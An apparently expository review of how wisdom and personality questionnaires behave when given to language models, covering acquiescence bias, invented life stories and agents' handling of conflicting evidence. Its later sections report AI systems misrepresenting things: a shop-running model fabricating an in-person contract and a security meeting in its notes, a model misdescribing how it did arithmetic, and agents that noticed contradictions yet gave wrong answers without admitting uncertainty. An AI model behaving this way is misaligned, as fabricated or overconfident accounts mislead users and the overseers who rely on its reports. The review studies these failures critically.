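| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Describe both groups with the same dimensions |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Compare how the trait relates to other things, such as behaviour |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Compare average scores |

The claim that a model is wiser than the average person requires scalar invariance. Suppose the calm item has the same loading in models and people, but post-training has taught models to claim calmness, so their intercept is 4.3 instead of 3.5. A model with average calmness would then look 1.3 standard deviations calmer than the average person on this item (0.8 divided by 0.6).

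To test invariance, researchers force the loadings to be equal in both groups, then the intercepts as well, and see how much worse the fit becomes at each step. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this for men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI, a measure of fit, was .954 with only the grouping of items held equal, .953 with equal loadings (the metric test) and .932 with equal intercepts too (the scalar test). By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than .01 is too large, so the simulated groups passed the metric test and failed the scalar one. Because the test compared two simulated groups, passing it wouldn't have shown that either group resembled real people.

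Scalar invariance is a demanding standard, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that researchers dispute whether comparisons between human cultures require it. But if a questionnaire fails even the more basic test of metric invariance, a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing in the two groups.

### Runs, personas and models as respondents

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ. With language models, the respondents can be repeated runs of one model, characters that one model plays, or different models, and the choice affects what the factors mean.

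Repeated runs of one model differ because tokens are sampled at random. If each item is asked in its own conversation and the settings stay the same, answers to different items can correlate across runs only by chance. If the items are asked in a single conversation, answers can also correlate because earlier ones influence later ones. Neither kind of correlation is evidence of how models differ from one another.

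*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared about 400 runs from each of three GPT models with 365 people in Britain on two questionnaires, one covering six broad personality traits and the other dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same rating in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The confirmatory analysis of the six traits gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. In an exploratory analysis, both models' first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. The human data didn't fit well in the confirmatory analysis either (CFI .75), but the items mostly grouped as expected.

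The average scores would not have shown this. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its runs that scored higher on cruelty also scored higher on honesty and humility, with a correlation of .40, compared with −.33 in people. The other three dark traits each correlated with honesty and humility at .41. Such similar correlations suggest that the runs differed in some general way of responding rather than in cruelty.

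In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. None of the models produced the clean five-factor pattern found in people. The comparative fit index (CFI) for the five-factor model ranged from .24 to .58, compared with .71 for people on a similar questionnaire. Yet the internal consistency of the scales averaged .70 to .94, which would normally look respectable.

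These models are several generations old, and some later persona studies came closer to the human pattern. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) describes an experiment by de Winter and colleagues in which 2,000 GPT-4 personas produced a clear Big Five structure on a ten-item questionnaire. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models real people's survey answers and asked them to respond as those people. On one questionnaire, Gemma 4 reproduced the five groups of items however much information it was given about each person, while three other models did so only under some conditions. But no comparison with the real respondents achieved metric invariance, and loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items.

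A persona study mainly tests what a model has learned about how people's answers correlate, which is useful to a researcher who wants simulated participants. To compare the wisdom of different models, researchers need the models to answer as themselves.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated each of 56 models as one respondent. They gave the models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered, along with 24 measures of risk-taking. Each item had its own conversation, and the temperature was zero. Their equation for respondent *i*'s rating of item *j* is

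*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the trait, *b* is the response bias and *ε* is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" on a neuroticism scale, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, such as "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale the midpoint is 3, so the expected rating is *θ* + *b* for a forward item and 6 − *θ* + *b* for a reversed one. A higher *θ* therefore raises the forward rating and lowers the reversed one, while a higher *b* raises both.

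This makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a model's average rating is 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reversed ones:

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2

bias = (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0

The model is barely above the midpoint on the trait, but it tends to agree with everything. A researcher would report a score of 4.2 using only the forward items, or 2.2 using only the reversed items with their scores flipped as usual.

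If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward items will agree less with the reversed ones, so scores on the two sets will correlate negatively. The correlation will be positive if respondents differ mainly in bias.

| Trait | Correlation in models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
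| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

Under the equation, bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the differences, where *ρ* is this correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues estimate it at 81–90% in models and 9–16% in people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Leaving them out lowers the models' correlations only to between .55 and .74. The result also hardly changed when the researchers dropped the reversed items that contained words such as "not", so trouble with negation doesn't explain it either.

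These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any single answer is bias. The share due to bias would also be high if models hardly differed in the trait, perhaps because their developers all trained them towards a similar character. A high share therefore doesn't prove that the trait estimate of 3.2 is meaningless, but it does mean that ranking models by raw scores on a one-sided scale would mostly order them by bias.

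The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23 across the instruments, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for people. The figure for people somewhat understates how biased individuals are, because those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree cancel each other out in an average. The proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues tested them in April and May 2026, and the newest models may be even less biased. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

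Some of the models leaned towards disagreement, so the bias isn't just a habit of pleasing the user. It also differs from giving socially desirable answers, which Salecha and colleagues found. A model that makes itself look good by rating itself high on calmness and low on worry moves its forward and reversed ratings in opposite directions, so the equation includes this distortion in the trait estimate. Balanced items can therefore correct for a tendency to agree but not for socially desirable answers.

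Reliability figures can hide the problem. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between a scale's items depended almost entirely on the share of reversed items (*r* = −.95, against −.41 in people). The models' internal consistency reached .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but the average correlation fell to about zero on balanced scales. This may also partly explain why Sühr and colleagues found good internal consistency alongside such poor fit, since their models clearly tended to agree.

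### Whether models have a structure of their own

Models' answers may still have a structure, but a different one from people's. Contreras found five factors using a questionnaire with about half its items reverse-keyed, but they were not the Big Five. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, found two factors in models' answers to existing human questionnaires: distress and loss of control, and warmth and meaning. They then wrote new items for both factors and gave them to 41 models. Scores for the same factor on differently worded forms correlated at .84 on average, compared with .27 for scores on different factors.

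Raw scores on these scales still correlated at about .6 with a measure of yes-saying, as expected when only 4 of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed. But yes-saying alone would push both scales the same way and produce one factor instead of two. Controlling for it in a larger group of models reduced the correlation between the two scales from .36 to .03.

The questionnaire didn't show metric invariance between models before and after post-training, mainly because of the distress items. A scale can evidently measure different things in two groups even when both are language models.

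### The wisdom scales most exposed to bias

Researchers don't agree on the structure of wisdom scales even in people. García-Campayo, del Hoyo and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Wisdom Structure*, gave a Spanish translation of Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale to 624 people and failed to recover its three dimensions, because many items loaded on more than one factor. A new short version with the same three dimensions fit fairly well (CFI .946), but a general factor accounted for only 53% of the variance its items shared. The researchers concluded that the short version measures more than one thing.

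People's answers to Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale don't always form its five intended factors either. Fung, Chow and Cheung (2020), in *Development and validation of a brief self-assessed wisdom scale*, tested the five-factor structure on 157 older people in Hong Kong and found that it fit poorly (CFI .887, RMSEA .126). Translation and the small sample may have contributed, but a Portuguese study had also found different factors, and Webster had reported some overlap between humour and openness. If a language model's answers didn't form five factors, that alone wouldn't set it apart from people.

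The two scales also differ greatly in keying. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, Meyer and colleagues' equation implies that

expected score = trait + bias × (1 − 2*p*)

A balanced scale has a *p* of one half, so the bias cancels out. García-Campayo and colleagues' list of reverse-scored items implies that agreement lowers the score on 31 of Ardelt's 39 items. Fung and colleagues reduced Webster's scale to nine items, and agreement raises the score on all of them. The last column below shows what would happen to a model with a bias of +1.0, inferred from the keying because nobody has tested it on models.

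| Scale | Items on which agreeing lowers the score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Webster's scale, nine-item form | 0 of 9 | +1.00 |
| Ardelt's scale, cognitive items | 14 of 14 | −1.00 |
| Ardelt's scale, affective items | 10 of 13 | −0.54 |
| Ardelt's scale, reflective items | 7 of 12 | −0.17 |
| Ardelt's scale, all items | 31 of 39 | −0.59 |

Webster's scale and Ardelt's cognitive items are the most exposed to a bias toward agreement, which raises scores on Webster's and lowers them on Ardelt's. The full 40-item version of Webster's scale is probably almost as exposed as the short form, because nearly all its items are forward-keyed. The model in the earlier example, with a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, would score about 4.2 on a five-point version of Webster's scale and 2.6 on Ardelt's items. One researcher might call the model wise and another unwise only because the two measures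 differ in how often agreement raises the score.

This leads to a prediction that would be easy to test. In the Austrian sample, people's scores on the two scales correlated at .26. Suppose that both scales measure the same trait, and that bias accounts for 85% of the differences between models and the trait for 15%, roughly as in the personality data. Ignoring noise, models' scores on Webster's nine items and Ardelt's full scale would then correlate at about −.5. A clearly positive correlation would be evidence that bias matters less for wisdom scales than for personality questionnaires.

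The San Diego Wisdom Scale mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so it is probably less affected by agreement bias, but its short forms need checking. For the spirituality item in the seven-item version, Thomas and colleagues chose "My spiritual belief gives me inner strength" over the reverse-keyed "There is no existence of the soul after death". They had good reasons, including that the item they chose is shorter and distinguishes better between people. But with only seven items, that choice changes the score of a model with an agreement bias of 1.0 by about 0.29 points.

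Glück and colleagues suspected that the many reversed items on Ardelt's scale lower its reliability in people and favor those who reason well, and they suggested adding a short intelligence test. For models, balanced items seem worth using despite these drawbacks. A researcher could give each forward item a reversed partner, such as "I get flustered when things go wrong" for the item about staying calm. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, reversing the order of the response options for half the items. Nobody has tried it yet, and reversing the options for every item didn't help.

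### Predicting correlations from wording

Hommel and Arslan showed in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales* that a program can predict much of the factor structure found in people's answers from the text of the items. So even if a balanced wisdom scale produced the same structure in models as in people, that wouldn't prove that models have the trait.

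Hommel and Arslan's program turns each item into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The language model they started from was poor at recognising opposites. It rated "I am the life of the party" about as similar to "I keep in the background" as to "I make friends easily". They trained it first on pairs of contradictory sentences, then on correlations between items in existing survey data. They then used it to predict the correlations among 246 new items and checked the predictions against answers from 387 Americans.

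Across 30,135 pairs of items, the predicted correlations correlated with the real ones at .59. For correlations between scales, they did so at .84. Accuracy for item pairs varied by subject, from .34 for attitudes to .75 for work.

The program only compares sentences, so it has no level of calmness or compassion to report. Similarly, a language model playing hundreds of characters may give related ratings to "I remain calm under pressure" and "I am able to recover well from emotional stress" because it has learned that people who claim one usually claim the other. A match with the human factor structure would then show that the model has learned what the items mean and something about people.

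This argument has limits. Hommel and Arslan's program was trained on people's answers to other items, so it didn't use dictionary meanings alone. A correlation of .59 also leaves about two-thirds of the variation between item pairs unexplained. And people's answers must depend on the meaning of the items too, or questionnaires wouldn't work. Unlike models' scores, though, people's wisdom scores have some support from outside the questionnaire, such as the higher scores of Austrians whom others had nominated as wise.

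Where the loadings in Zhang and Ma's study differed between simulated and real people, they were often stronger in the simulated people. We would expect this if the simulated answers followed the meaning of the items too closely. Real people are less consistent, and someone who is calm in every emergency at work may still lose their temper over a parking space.

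## Tests that ask about the respondent's own life

Most questionnaire items ask what respondents are like in general, so people who lose their temper over parking spaces may still rate themselves as calm. Some psychologists instead use tests that ask about things that have happened to the respondent, but a language model doesn't have the kind of past these tests require.

### Interviews about hard times

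The psychologists Bluck and Glück reasoned that if wisdom comes from experience, it shouldn't come automatically with age. In the theory they later developed, wisdom depends on what people bring to their hardest experiences: a sense of mastery, openness, reflectivity, emotion regulation and empathy. They call it the MORE model, after the initials.

Researchers had good reason to ask about hard times. *Measuring Wisdom* (Glück, 2017) reports that when interviewers asked people to recall doing something wise, about 90% of the stories concerned fundamental matters such as major decisions, conflicts and losses. Recreating such events in a laboratory would be difficult and ethically doubtful. Hypothetical dilemmas are easy to set, but they leave out strong emotion and self-concern, which Glück and Weststrate point out may stop people from using the wisdom they have.

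In *More on the MORE Life Experience Model*, Glück, Bluck and Weststrate (2018) explain how they scored the conflict interviews in the Austrian study. Participants listed the serious conflicts in their lives, chose the most difficult one and told the story in their own words before answering questions. Two trained students then rated each transcript from 0 to 3 on each of the five resources. Each resource has two sides, and the speaker must show both to get a 3. For mastery, this means acting on what can be changed and accepting what can't. Because tolerance is so socially desirable, a high rating for openness also requires that the speaker say nothing intolerant elsewhere in the interview.

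Participants have something to defend when they recall a conflict from their own lives. To score high on reflectivity, they have to question their own part in it, even though it may still hurt. One participant had felt unappreciated by their father, but now thought that he probably had appreciated them and that the problem was how they saw themselves. A dilemma about a stranger doesn't require that kind of admission.

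The ratings predicted Berlin scores moderately well, with a standardised weight of .45 among 82 participants. But people who spoke wisely about one event often didn't do so about another. Ratings based on different definitions of wisdom agreed well within a single interview, while the average correlation across a participant's two interviews was only .31. With a correlation that low, researchers would need to ask each person about nine or so events to reach a reliability of .80.

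### Three other ways to use the past

Charlotte Mickler and Ursula Staudinger designed the Bremen wisdom paradigm to measure personal wisdom, because people often find it hard to apply general insights to their own lives. Participants think aloud about themselves as a friend: how they typically behave, how they handle difficult situations, what their strengths and weaknesses are, and why they act as they do. Raters score five criteria that parallel the Berlin ones:

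- rich self-knowledge
- knowing how to grow and to regulate oneself
- awareness of how one's life is tied to other people and circumstances
- self-criticism balanced with self-esteem
- tolerance of ambiguity

Participants base these self-descriptions on memory, including memories of times when they were a bad friend. Mickler and Staudinger tested 83 adults aged 20 to 40 and 78 aged 60 to 80. The older group did as well as the younger group on the first two criteria but worse on the other three. Their explanation, according to the summary in evidencebasedwisdom's *Personal Wisdom*, is that older people may protect a positive view of their lives by looking away from their faults. Personal wisdom was also most strongly linked to a medium number of major life events. Too few may offer little to learn from, and too many can be overwhelming.

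The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, by Justin Brienza and colleagues, is a compromise between an interview and a questionnaire that takes less work than an interview. Respondents recall a recent conflict with another person and answer questions about the situation and how they experienced it, which helps them remember it accurately. They then rate how far they reasoned in the ways that Grossmann's coders look for, and how far they took an outsider's view. The ratings are therefore about what respondents did on one occasion rather than what kind of person they think they are. Brienza and colleagues found that scores were unrelated to socially desirable responding, a clear advantage over general self-ratings.

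They suggest collecting two to five conflicts per person, which may be too few. If scores on different conflicts correlate at only about .20, as in Grossmann's diary study, the average of five scores has a reliability of about .56.

Jeffrey Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale asks about the past most directly. Webster came to study wisdom through research on reminiscence, as he explains in an interview in evidencebasedwisdom's *Wisdom Profiles*. He defines wisdom partly as using critical life experiences to help oneself and others develop. A stranger's dilemma can't show whether a respondent has had such experiences, so eight of his 40 items ask about them, for example "I have had to make many important life decisions". Another eight ask how people reflect on their past. Respondents earn points on these 16 items just for claiming to have the memories and to think about them.

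### Decline, invent or translate

A language model asked about the worst conflict of its life can decline to answer, make up a life story, or reinterpret the question as one about how it works.

A model that declines to answer because it has never had a family or a friend is probably being truthful, but its response gives the raters nothing to score. If researchers score refusals anyway, the most truthful model will end up at the bottom, because 0 on the MORE scale means "no indication of the resource". Excluding refusals will limit the comparison to models that invented a story.

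Webster's scale has the same problem. Suppose two models both give themselves a 5 on the 24 items about humour, openness and emotional regulation. One truthfully gives a 1 on all 16 items about experience and reminiscence, while the other claims an eventful past and gives a 5 there too. If all the items are forward-keyed, the truthful model averages (24 × 5 + 16 × 1)/40, or 3.4, and the other averages 5.0. The model that made up a past would look wiser than the Austrian nominees, who averaged 4.62, and the truthful one less wise than the other Austrians, who averaged 4.27. The truthful model's low score may be right under Webster's definition of wisdom, but the other model's high score is unjustified because it depends on false answers.

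Models sometimes invent a life unprompted. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office. According to the company's report, *Project Vend*, the model claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series. It later told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. That model is several generations old, and newer ones may be better at keeping to the facts, but asking a model for its life story invites this kind of invention.

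Translating the question to fit a model's circumstances may produce an answer as fictional as one about a brother, though it seems more honest. A model might answer that its hardest conflicts are with users who insist on a wrong answer, and that over time it has learned to stand its ground politely. But a model without memory between conversations can't recall those users, and it can't have learned anything from them since its training ended.

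Even a model's account of what it has just done can be false. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as a person would, but its internal activity showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. If a model can't accurately report how it did a sum, there is little reason to trust its unsupported account of how it handles anger. The studies by Contreras and by Han and colleagues support this doubt, since models' self-descriptions mostly failed to predict their behaviour.

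### Why an invented story scores well

Here is an invented answer to the question about a serious conflict:

> My brother and I didn't speak for two years. I wanted Dad to live with me, he wanted a nursing home, and I told him he only cared about the money. I was furious, and I was ashamed too, because I was worn out and half wanted the nursing home myself. He was the one who'd been driving over at three in the morning, and I think he heard me saying that none of it counted. We won't get those years back, and Dad didn't live to see us make up. But I rang him in the end, and when his wife fell ill I asked what he needed instead of telling him. I no longer think there's only one decent way to look after a parent.

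The scores below apply the published descriptions. Trained raters might well disagree with some of them.

| Resource | Score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 3 | The speaker accepts that the two years are gone and acts on what can still change. |
| Openness | 2 | The last sentence shows tolerance of other choices, but there is little about new experiences. |
| Reflectivity | 2 | The speaker admits fault but says little about the wider causes of the quarrel. |
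| Emotion regulation | 2 | The speaker describes mixed feelings well but says less about managing them. |
| Empathy | 3 | The speaker sees the quarrel from the brother's side and later offers help. |

A total of 12 out of 15 is high, and the score doesn't depend on whether the brother existed. Under the rules, raters judge how someone talks about an event. They check whether the interview is consistent with itself, but they don't check it against the facts.

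When people describe their own lives, it is usually reasonable to score the story without checking every detail. Memories are never exact, and Glück and colleagues note that people often build the stories of their past together with others. Someone who gets the year of a quarrel wrong can still show how they have come to terms with it. But this assumes that the quarrel happened and that admitting fault was difficult for the speaker. An author can give a character a flaw without admitting one of their own. A story that a model invents about its life is therefore closer to a Berlin dilemma that the model has both written and answered. It could be fair evidence of general wisdom, because writing it takes some knowledge of families, but it can't show insight into the model's own life.

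Inventing the event also lets a model choose one that it can discuss wisely. The Austrians had to discuss real conflicts from their own lives, which is perhaps one reason they did much better on some than on others. It is also easy to guess what a wise narrator should sound like. Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019), in *Wisdom and value orientations*, found that people consistently expect the wise to care about others, tolerate differences and think for themselves. Yet scores on several wisdom tests did not correlate with people's actual values, so a narrator can fit this picture without resembling the people who score well.

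Glück suspects that highly intelligent people can fake wisdom. She remembers a man in his thirties who gave wise-sounding answers to a Berlin dilemma and seemed to know exactly what the researchers wanted to hear, but she doubted that he would act half as wisely in real life. Questions about his own past would at least limit such a man to things that happened, unless he was willing to lie, but they don't limit a model that makes up a past.

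An experiment could show how much the truth of a story affects its score. Each participant would describe one real conflict and one made-up conflict, and the raters wouldn't know which was which. If the made-up stories scored as high as the real ones, the ratings would mostly measure knowledge of people and storytelling skill. A simpler check for a model is to ask it the same question in 20 fresh conversations. A person has one worst conflict, or perhaps a few that were about equally bad. A model that describes a conflict with a brother in one conversation, a business partner in another and an ex-wife in a third is making the stories up.

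A model could use the same trick on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. The questions that help people remember a conflict would help a model embellish an invented one. The model's ratings would then probably fit the story, because the story is already in the conversation. That consistency could look like accurate recall.

### How readily models claim an inner life

Models differ in how readily they claim human experiences, and this can affect their scores on many questionnaires at once. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion, values and well-being. None of the 45 is a wisdom scale. Each request contained one item, and the standard prompt didn't specify who was answering.

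The researchers gave each model one score per questionnaire, then looked for the weighted combination of the 45 scores that varied most between models. This combination explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next one explained 12.0%. Models' scores on it ranged from 8.05 for a small Cohere model to −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so models from the same developer can score very differently.

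To find out what the component meant, the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. This typically reduced the variance of the models' answers to an item by 61%. The drop was especially large for some items about inner experience. For "I can close my eyes and easily picture a scene that I have experienced", the variance was 13.5 times as high under the standard prompt as under the typical-human prompt. A score that gave more weight to items with large drops correlated at .86 with the component, although both came from the same answers. The models seem to describe human experience in similar ways but differ in whether they attribute it to themselves.

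That explains only part of the component. Some of the increased agreement probably came from the word "typical", which encourages safe answers, and items about persistence and dress also showed large drops. Three psychology students rated about 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Agreement with an item tended to go with a higher component score if the item described inner life (*r* = .23) and a lower one if agreeing would make a good impression (*r* = −.39). Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the differences between items. None of them measures a simple habit of agreeing, which Meyer and colleagues found was strong in personality questionnaires and which may account for some of the rest.

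One of the six properties was how much an item depends on a human body, life history or relationships. This property would be the most useful for judging Webster's scale, but the students hardly agreed on it (an alpha of .10, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore doesn't show whether items that need a human past affect models differently from other items about inner life. Webster's items on experience and reminiscence involve both a human past and inner life, and a model's answers to them would probably depend heavily on how readily it claims to be like a person.

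Plisiecki and colleagues also tried a third prompt, which told the models to answer as themselves by translating the experience in each item into whatever corresponded to it in their own functioning. The models' answers varied about 20% more than under the standard prompt. Their ranking on the score weighted towards items with large drops also changed considerably, with a rank correlation of .48 between the two prompts. Perhaps each model translated the items differently, in which case they were answering different questions when they rated the same item.

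Asking the model for a typical human's answers avoids most of these difficulties and also produced fewer unusable replies. But a wisdom score obtained this way would reflect how the model portrays an average person.

### Conversation logs and agent memory

A model does leave records of what it has done, so a researcher could give it the log of a real conversation in which a user accused it of ruining a wedding speech, then ask the interview questions about what happened, how the user felt, and what it would do differently. Raters could fix the main weakness in the scoring rules by checking each claim against the log and giving no credit for insights into things that never happened.

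The model would still be reading about the quarrel rather than remembering it. To test whether it matters that the model wrote the replies, the researcher could also show it another model's log and tell it that it wrote those replies too. If it takes responsibility just as thoughtfully for the other model's mistakes, its answer shows skill at analysing transcripts but gives no evidence of self-knowledge.

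Agents that keep notes between sessions have something closer to a history. An agent that runs a shop might offend a supplier in March, make a note of it and deal with the same supplier again in June. The interviewer could ask what happened later and what the agent learned, as in the Austrian interviews, and compare the answer with the agent's June emails.

But the notes are not a reliable record. In *Project Vend*, after staff questioned the model's claim that it would make deliveries in person, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Researchers would also need independent logs.

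| What memory provides in people | Log of one conversation | Agent's lasting memory |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to check the story against | Yes | Only with independent logs |
| A part that the respondent played | Yes, if the same model wrote the replies | Yes, unless the model has been replaced |
| Later events and lessons | Rarely | Yes |
| Decades of varied experience | No | No |
| A personal cost to admitting fault | No evidence of one | No evidence of one |

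The last row matters most to Monika Ardelt, who argues that only insights people have realised in their own lives count as wisdom. In her view, everyone knows the proverbs, but people need personal experience to live by them. We cannot tell from a log that the quarrel over the wedding speech was painful for the model, so we cannot use the log to support the model's agreement with Webster's item about overcoming painful events.

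Agent memory allows an experiment that is impossible with people. Researchers could pair each of two models with the notes from each of two shops and interview all four combinations. If the scores depend mainly on the notes, the test is measuring the shop's history and how well someone wrote it down. If they depend mainly on the model, the shop's history has little effect, and researchers might have learned as much about the model from a hypothetical dilemma, with far less work.

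## Wise answers and wise conduct

An agent that runs a shop might give a thoughtful account of a quarrel it handled badly with a supplier and then handle the next one just as badly. In the human case, Ardelt and the Berlin group disagreed about whether knowing what a wise person would say makes someone wise.

### Ardelt and the Berlin group

In *Measuring Wisdom and Its Relation to Character and Virtues* (2017), Ardelt classes both the Berlin dilemmas and Grossmann's conflict stories as measures of general wisdom, by which she means the products of wisdom, such as proverbs and holy scriptures, rather than how wise a person is. Nobody would call a book of proverbs wise, even though it contains a great deal of knowledge about life. She has also compared the Berlin group's idea of wisdom to "cold" cognition.

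Baltes and Kunzmann (2004) replied in *The Two Faces of Wisdom* that there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom. Researchers can treat it as expert knowledge, judgement and advice about difficult matters of life, or look for it in wise people and what they produce. Baltes and Kunzmann argued that studying people gives only an approximation, because even the wisest person falls short of the ideal. They also denied that their conception was cold, arguing that emotional, motivational and social factors help people acquire this knowledge and accompany it.

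It seems fair to study knowledge about life separately from conduct, much as an examiner can test medical knowledge without watching an operation. But doing so means accepting that a high score doesn't make anyone wise in Ardelt's sense. The point about emotional and social factors is also less useful for models. People who were more open to experience tended to have higher Berlin scores, but they had to acquire their knowledge by living. A model can acquire the same knowledge from text, without any of the qualities that usually accompany it in a person.

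### Solomon's paradox

People often give better advice than they follow. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested whether people also reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They named the effect after King Solomon, who was famous for his counsel but helped to ruin his kingdom through poor judgement in his own life.

In their first experiment, 104 students in relationships imagined that a partner had admitted to having sex with a close friend. About half imagined their own partner, and the rest imagined their best friend's. The students then rated how important it was to have more information and to look for a compromise, and how far they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the situation might develop, which judges counted without knowing whose partner had cheated. Students who had imagined their friend's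 problem scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher.

The second experiment used the same story with 120 students but varied how the students thought about it. Some asked themselves "Why am I feeling this way?", while others used their own name and "he" or "she". Those who thought about their own problem in the third person scored about as high as those who thought about their friend's. In the third experiment, 469 adults imagined a betrayal by someone close. Thinking in the third person helped again, though it may not have fully closed the gap between reasoning about their own problem and a friend's. People in their sixties and seventies showed the same gap as people under 40 and scored no higher overall, so the advantage that older people had with strangers' conflicts in Michigan didn't extend to their own or a friend's problems.

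The gap is probably smaller than the first experiment suggests. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 0.42). With a difference of that size, a random person reasoning about someone else's conflict would outscore one reasoning about their own conflict about 59% of the time. The average was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. We would expect this pattern if small studies that found nothing tended to go unpublished, but there were too few studies to test for that.

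A newer study, *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026), also found a small effect. It asked 469 Chinese and American adults about real conflicts. On a five-point scale, Americans averaged 3.74 for a friend's conflict and 3.58 for their own. Chinese participants averaged 3.97 and 3.92, with no clear gap. The size of the gap didn't differ significantly between the two countries.

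It's also debatable whether every lower score means less wisdom. A student whose own partner has just slept with a friend loses points for saying that compromise isn't important, but that answer could reflect either poor reasoning or self-respect.

More importantly, these studies measured how people said they would think and did not observe what they did. Direct evidence that wisdom scores predict conduct is hard to find. Ardelt reports that many wisdom measures correlate with indicators of character and virtue, and Grossmann's high scorers had better relationships. Both findings are encouraging, but neither is a record of how people behaved in a quarrel.

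### The same gap in a model

A model may give wise advice about a dilemma someone describes but act less wisely when it has to handle the dilemma itself, with tools, incomplete information and a user who pushes back. Most models would probably say that people should check the facts before accusing a colleague, but a model with access to the user's email and instructions to send the accusation might not check them first.

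If a model's answers were wiser than its conduct, the causes would probably differ from those of the similar gap in people, who tend to reason more wisely about others' problems than their own. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, studied 399 people and linked the human gap to differences in positive mood and in how far people looked beyond themselves. A model could show a gap without having moods. Someone who describes a dilemma to a model has already picked out the facts that matter, whereas a model working as an agent may have to find them among hundreds of emails. Training may also have rewarded the model for finishing tasks and pleasing users, and stopping to ask a question can interfere with both.

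### Agents that notice a conflict and keep quiet

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied what agents do when they meet conflicting information. Some tasks paired a factual question with two passages that contradicted each other. Others came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three benchmarks that require many steps of searching and calculation. From these benchmarks, the researchers chose questions where the model had answered wrongly from memory and kept its answer when asked to check it.

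They tested five combinations of model and agent software, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a small Nemotron model. A model coder read the record of each task and judged three things:

- **Identify:** whether the agent noticed the conflict along the way
- **Solve:** whether it then made a new tool call, without repeating earlier ones, and finished the task
- **Escalate:** whether it told the user that it was uncertain, in cases where its final answer was wrong

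Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% for identifying conflicts on BrowseComp, on a measure that also penalises false alarms. It got 52 of the 116 conflict questions wrong and admitted uncertainty in none of those answers. In some cases, it may have had no conflict to report because it never found the contrary evidence. But a 90% score requires noticing at least 82% of the conflicts, so the agent must have noticed one in at least 30 or so of the questions it got wrong.

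Agents with the same accuracy could also differ in how often they admitted uncertainty. When the two passages contradicted each other, Nemotron and GPT-5 each answered about 3% of the questions correctly, but Nemotron admitted uncertainty in 68% of its wrong answers and GPT-5 in 3%. Across the tasks, the more accurate agents tended to admit uncertainty less often when they were wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may encourage this, because a guess might be right while "I don't know" always counts as wrong.

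The exact percentages are uncertain because the model coder agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 72% of the final answers they checked, but that agreement is still high enough to distinguish 68% from 3%.

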